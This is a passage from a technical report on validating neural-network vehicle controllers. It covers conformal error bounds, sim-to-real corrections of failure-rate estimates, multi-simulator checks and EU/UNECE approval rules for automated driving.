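Later methods let the bound vary with the vehicle's state and command, since a car may follow its model closely on a straight road and poorly in a sharp turn. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) calculates such a bound between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does the same for a simulator with random behaviour and gives the probability that the bound holds. Simulated data make both bounds easy to calculate, but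 neither bound measures the gap between the simulator and a real vehicle. In the 2024 paper, successful transfer depends on the simulator closely resembling the real world.

### Bounding the network's error on camera images

Verisig could handle about 40 laser distances, but one of TaxiNet's colour images contains 216,000 numbers, so Waite and colleagues avoid modelling the image. They measure the error v in the network's position estimates and bound it using conformal prediction. The reachability analysis then covers any error within that bound.

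The TaxiNet steering equations show how such a bound might be used. Constant errors of up to 0.5 metres in position and 1 degree in heading would leave the aircraft at most about 1.1 metres from the centreline, within Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. Errors that change from image to image could push it further, so the analysis also has to consider the worst sequence of errors.

A single bound on the network's error for the whole drive can be too loose to prove anything. If the network is accurate on straight roads but poor near bends, the analysis must assume the poor accuracy everywhere. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible positions into M regions and calculate a separate bound for each. To keep the total probability of an error beyond its bound below α, they allow each region a probability of only α/M.

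They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true speed. With seven regions, the widest range of positions that the car might occupy at one time was 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An existing method, whose bound varied with time instead of position, gave a widest range of 0.225. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tuned the existing method better and reduced that range to 0.177.

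On a real vehicle, tighter bounds would require more runs. A 95% guarantee with seven regions needs at least 139 runs instead of 19, because each region's bound must hold with a probability of about 99.3%. An accurate positioning system would also have to record the vehicle's true state throughout.

The controller under test would have to drive the vehicle during these runs, because the method assumes that all the data came from that controller. A pilot who kept an aircraft on the centreline while taxiing would collect few images from the positions the network might reach after a mistake. Waite and colleagues leave it to future work to use data from a different controller and to extend a guarantee from a simulation or laboratory to a deployed system.

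Geng and colleagues also studied the F1TENTH car, using the motion parameters that Ivanov's team had measured. They replaced the exact model of each laser ray with a bound on the network's error. In simulation, they verified with 95% confidence that the car would stay about 21 centimetres from the walls for 5 seconds. If they calibrated the error bound on real runs in a hallway with reflections, it would include the errors those reflections cause. The bound might then be too large for the proof to succeed, but the engineer would learn of the problem before deployment.

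Camera-based work has also moved towards warnings during a drive. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a network's estimated probability that an image-controlled car will stay safe. Its test environments include a Donkey Car. The researchers preferred such environments to recorded robot data because real recordings rarely contain enough safety violations.

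### When the light, the site or the speed changes

A conformal bound is valid only if future drives resemble the ones used to calculate it. In the Mountain Car tests, Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a change from the network's training data, which varied only in contrast. But the runs used to calculate the bound had the same blur. The guarantee therefore covers a change the engineers had already measured, but not new fog or glare.

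The F1TENTH tests show how easily the premise can fail. With the hallway's dimensions and the controllers unchanged, uncovering the reflective surfaces reduced the two verified DDPG controllers' safe runs from 18 out of 20 to 2 out of 20. A new room had a similar effect on the Donkey Car's camera network in the four-setting study. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) also found that a walking robot's measured sim-to-real gap could be used to distinguish between environments.

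The bound also depends on speed. If the simulator underestimates the controller's delay, the resulting error grows with speed, so a δ measured at low speed could be too small at a higher speed.

A guarantee can weaken considerably even if only a minority of drives take place in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose engineers calibrate a bound to hold in 95% of daylight drives, but 20% of later drives take place at dusk and all of them exceed it. The bound then holds in only 0.8 × 95% = 76% of drives.

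The engineers could include dusk by choosing calibration conditions at random, in proportion to how often the vehicle will meet them. The bound would again hold in 95% of all drives, but the failures can be concentrated in a rare and dangerous condition. If 5% of drives took place in heavy rain, the bound could fail in all of them without violating the guarantee.

A separate bound for each condition avoids this problem but needs many more runs. Three kinds of light, two sites and two speeds make 12 combinations, or 228 physical runs at 19 each. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs in half a day, that is more than nine half-days of driving, plus time to set up and wait for the right light. If that is too many runs, engineers could limit the guarantee to fewer conditions and have a monitor stop the vehicle when conditions fall outside that set. They would also need to show that the monitor detects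 this on real camera images.

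## Estimating real failure rates from few physical runs

Conformal bounds limit how far one new physical run can stray from its simulation. Engineers can estimate a vehicle's average failure rate by combining thousands of simulated drives with a few dozen matched physical ones. The physical runs correct the simulated failure rate, but this method reduces the physical testing needed only if the simulated and real vehicles usually fail on the same drives.

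### Why 8% of simulations is not 8% of drives

If a falsification program chooses 1,000 simulated drives and 80 fail, the 8% failure rate mostly reflects how well the program finds failures. The rover's typical 70% failure rate in simulated searches, for example, doesn't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Random sampling avoids this problem, but the sample may still contain the wrong mix of conditions. If the 1,000 drives comprise 500 by day with 10 failures and 500 by night with 70, the failure rates are 2% and 14%. A vehicle that makes 90% of its journeys by day would then fail in

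0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%

of its drives, even if the simulator were perfect. More generally, if the program draws a scenario x with probability q(x) and the vehicle meets it with probability p(x), the engineer can multiply each result by p(x)/q(x). This is called importance sampling. An adaptive search has no simple q(x), so it is easier to draw a separate random sample for estimating the rate.

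Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the real mix of conditions is hard to model. Even with the right mix, the simulator still makes errors that only physical runs can correct.

### Correcting the simulated rate

Let f be 1 if a simulated drive fails and 0 if it passes, and let Y be the same for the physical drive. The engineer simulates N randomly chosen drives, then draws n more from the same conditions and runs each of these both in simulation and on the vehicle. The corrected estimate is

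(average of f over the N drives) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

If the simulator fails too rarely, the second term is positive on average and raises the estimate by the right amount. The estimate is therefore correct on average however bad the simulator is. But a bad simulator makes it less precise, because the variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

A pair in which both drives pass or both fail contributes a difference of 0. If b is the share of pairs in which only the vehicle fails and c the share in which only the simulation fails, then

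Var(Y − f) = b + c − (b − c)².

Two invented cases show how much this matters. Both have 1,000 simulated drives with a failure rate of 8%, and 40 pairs.

| | Frequent disagreement | Rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2 | 3 |
| Only the vehicle fails | 3 | 1 |
| Only the simulation fails | 1 | 0 |
| Neither fails | 34 | 36 |
| Estimate from the 40 physical runs alone | 12.5% | 10% |
| Its standard error | 5.2 points | 4.7 points |
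| Corrected estimate | 13% | 10.5% |
| Its standard error | 5.0 points | 2.6 points |

With frequent disagreement, the correction is (3 − 1)/40, or 5 percentage points, and the thousand simulations improve precision about as much as four extra physical runs would. With rare disagreement, matching the precision of the 40 pairs without a simulator would take about 132 physical runs.

In the first case, even a million simulations would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points, because nearly all of it comes from the 40 differences.

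The 2.6-point figure in the second case is uncertain because it depends on a single disagreement. The exact 95% interval for the true share of disagreements runs from below 0.1% to 13%. With no disagreements, the formula would give the correction a standard error of zero, although the vehicle could still fail in up to 7% of drives that pass in simulation.

This makes the method unsuitable for proving that failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one drive in 1,000, an engineer needs 2,995 pairs without a missed failure. The same number of physical runs without a failure would show, without a simulator, that the vehicle fails in fewer than one drive in 1,000.

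The pairs must also be a random sample. Choosing physical tests by the network's uncertainty finds more failures, but it would bias the correction unless the engineer adjusted for how the tests were chosen. One option is to sample simulated failures and passes separately and weight the results by how common each group is. For the pedestrian crossing at GoMentum, the expected failures in 1,000 crossings are 13 that simulation predicted and 65 that it missed. That is a rate of 7.8%, almost four times the simulated rate. But even if the seven cases had been random samples of their groups, the standard error would be more than 6 percentage points.

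### Robot arms with 60 matched pairs

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim, their version of the paired correction, on a physical robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations of moving a tomato and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot network that they had trained further on seven objects.

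They rebuilt the robot, table and background in a simulator and made 3D models of about 120 real objects from photographs. A small change in an object's position could alter the result, so they simulated 20 slightly different positions for every physical one and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed in the simulated and physical trials. These steps made the simulated scores more predictive without extra physical trials.

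The table shows the results with 60 pairs. The last column compares the method with physical trials alone.

| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
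| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances suggest possible savings of 48% and 35% in the first two rows. The actual savings were smaller, probably because the confidence intervals are valid for small samples with any distribution of scores. For the tomato controller, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160.

The last row is the most relevant to a safe vehicle. Without the hardest position, the real robot scored 0.98 on average, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, as there would be with a car that almost never fails.

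The choice of extra simulations is also a weakness. Most of the objects in them came from a separate online collection, and π0 averaged 0.77 on these in simulation, compared with 0.82 on the simulated copies of the real objects. In the test with four positions, the corrected estimate would therefore be about 0.78, although the real robot averaged 0.83. The method assumes that both sets of objects come from the same population, and here they may not have. An engineer who simulates random roads but runs physical tests only on the roads of one test site would make the same mistake.

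### Giving the simulator less weight

The basic correction can be worse than ignoring the simulator, as it was in the last row of the table. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying the simulated results by a weight β. With the best weight, the variance is

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − r²N/(N + n)),

where r is the correlation between real and simulated results. If N is much larger than n, the share of physical tests saved is about r². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the tests, and 0.9 saves 81%. A simulator with no correlation gets a weight of zero.

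In the invented case with frequent disagreement, the best weight is about 0.56 and lowers the standard error from 5.0 to 4.7 points. The same calculation can be applied to the physical results from earlier in the report:

| Experiment | Correlation of pass/fail results | Saving at full weight | Saving at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Car, image corruptions | 0.63 | 25% | 40% |
| Rover, noise patches | 0.53 | None | 28% |

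The rover's simulator missed so many failures that using it at full weight would slightly increase the variance, but at about half weight it becomes useful. Both experiments used severe disturbances that made the vehicles fail in about 72% of physical tests, so the savings would probably not carry over to ordinary driving.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, tried their method on recordings of real driving. They paired 138 drives through intersections and 75 around bends with simulated versions from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They also added 781 intersection simulations and 423 bend simulations that had no matching real drive.

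The method cut the variance of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 83% at intersections and 70% on bends. At intersections, matching the precision of the 138 pairs without the simulator would have taken 807 real drives. The reported reductions for the average distance from the centreline were 82% and 74%, respectively.

These are averages over groups of drives, not failure rates. A car whose closest distance averages 10 metres could still hit something once in a thousand drives. The correlation for closest distance at intersections was 0.995, perhaps because the simulator copied the positions of other vehicles from the same recordings. The simulator might be much worse at predicting whether a car leaves its lane when the network misreads an image. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only average performance, and that real tests often over-represent interesting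 or dangerous situations.

Their other physical experiment was far less successful. They commanded a four-legged robot to walk at 200 combinations of speed and direction and measured how closely it followed each command. The correlation with simulation was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%.

The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the command and the simulated error. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that testing without the simulator would have taken 38% more real runs, but that figure leaves out the 50 training pairs. With those included, matching the 200 pairs would have taken about 212 real runs without the simulator, so the saving was only about 6%.

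A third experiment, on the nuPlan driving dataset, used a simulation that needs less compute to predict the results of one that needs more. This cut the number of higher-compute simulations needed for one measure by up to 58%, but the experiment did not use a real vehicle.

### Checking failures in a second simulator

Before using any track time, an engineer can replay a simulated failure in a second simulator to look for errors in the first.

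Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call two simulators used this way "digital siblings". They generated 10,260 test roads for three lane-keeping networks and ran them in both BeamNG and Udacity, which model vehicle motion differently. They grouped roads with the same number of turns and similar curvature, then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. A group therefore scored zero if the car always failed in one simulator but never in the other.

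The researchers compared these scores with failure rates in the Donkey Car simulator, which stood in for the real car. They did this for networks that drove on ordinary simulated images and for those that drove on images translated to look real. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
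| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combined score did better than either simulator in four of the six rows, but in two of those its lead over the better simulator was 0.01 or less. It mainly protects against choosing the worse simulator. The product is also a poor estimate of the failure rate itself, because it can never exceed the lower of the two simulators' rates and it misses any failure that one simulator misses completely.

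*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares simulators during the search for failures. Its tool, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and looks for roads on which the car strays far from its lane in both, by similar amounts. The researchers tested DAVE-2 and two newer lane-keeping networks with each possible pair of the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. They counted a failure as valid if it recurred in all five runs in the simulator left out of the search.

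On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches. However, to count as valid, a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators, while one from MultiSim had to recur in only one. If 70% of failures recurred in each extra simulator independently, 49% would recur in both. The extra check could therefore explain nearly all of MultiSim's advantage over single-simulator searches.

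The best pair of simulators also depended on the network. With BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for the second network, but only about 25% for the third. BeamNG and Udacity were the best pair for the third network, with 80% of failures valid, but only 55% were valid for DAVE-2.

Even the 99% may reflect the simulator used for checking more than the failures themselves. For that pair, the researchers checked failures in Udacity, and they noticed that its car could not steer as sharply as the others. A simulated car that struggles on tight bends will reproduce most failures found there, whether or not a real car would fail.

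### When two simulators share an error

Agreement between simulators is strong evidence of a real failure only if the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose a real car would fail on 100 of 1,000 roads, and each simulator correctly predicts 80 of those failures but also predicts failure on 90 roads the car would handle. With one simulator, 80 of the 170 predicted failures (47%) are real.

If the simulators' errors are independent, both will report about 64 of the genuine failures and 9 of the spurious ones, so 88% of these shared failures are genuine. Counting only shared failures also raises the number of genuine failures missed from 20 to 36. But if a shared flaw causes errors on exactly the same roads, both simulators will report all 170 failures, and still only 47% will be genuine.

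Simulators used in research share many simplifications. For the MultiSim tests, the researchers deliberately matched the scenes in all three simulators, each of which showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather.

Neither study used a real car to check the failures on which the simulators agreed. Biagiola and colleagues relied on the Donkey Car simulator, whose passes had proved unreliable in the earlier physical tests. A direct test would randomly sample failures found in only one simulator and failures found in both, then compare how often each kind recurs on the vehicle. An engineer could also use the combined verdict as f in the paired correction. If the second simulator helps, it will reduce the variance of Y − f.

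### What approval rules ask for

Regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems, and its Part 4 sets out principles for assessing the credibility of the "virtual toolchain" used to validate them. In March 2026, the Commission extended the regulation's scope beyond dual-mode vehicles, which can switch between manual and fully automated driving. It also aligned several definitions with those of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) (European Commission, 2026).

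UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as No. 185. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). The draft applied the credibility requirement to track and road tests as well as simulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

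Neither the EU nor the UN rules appear to set a numerical limit on how far simulated and physical results may differ. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel draft UN technical regulation, describes the regulation's approach as safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. The standard for the vehicle itself is also qualitative. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

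Without a fixed limit, much depends on which comparison the manufacturer chooses and whether the authority questions it. The authority could ask for more than an overall agreement rate: how the manufacturer selected the physical tests, how many fell into each of the four pass/fail combinations, and how many failures the simulator could still be missing.
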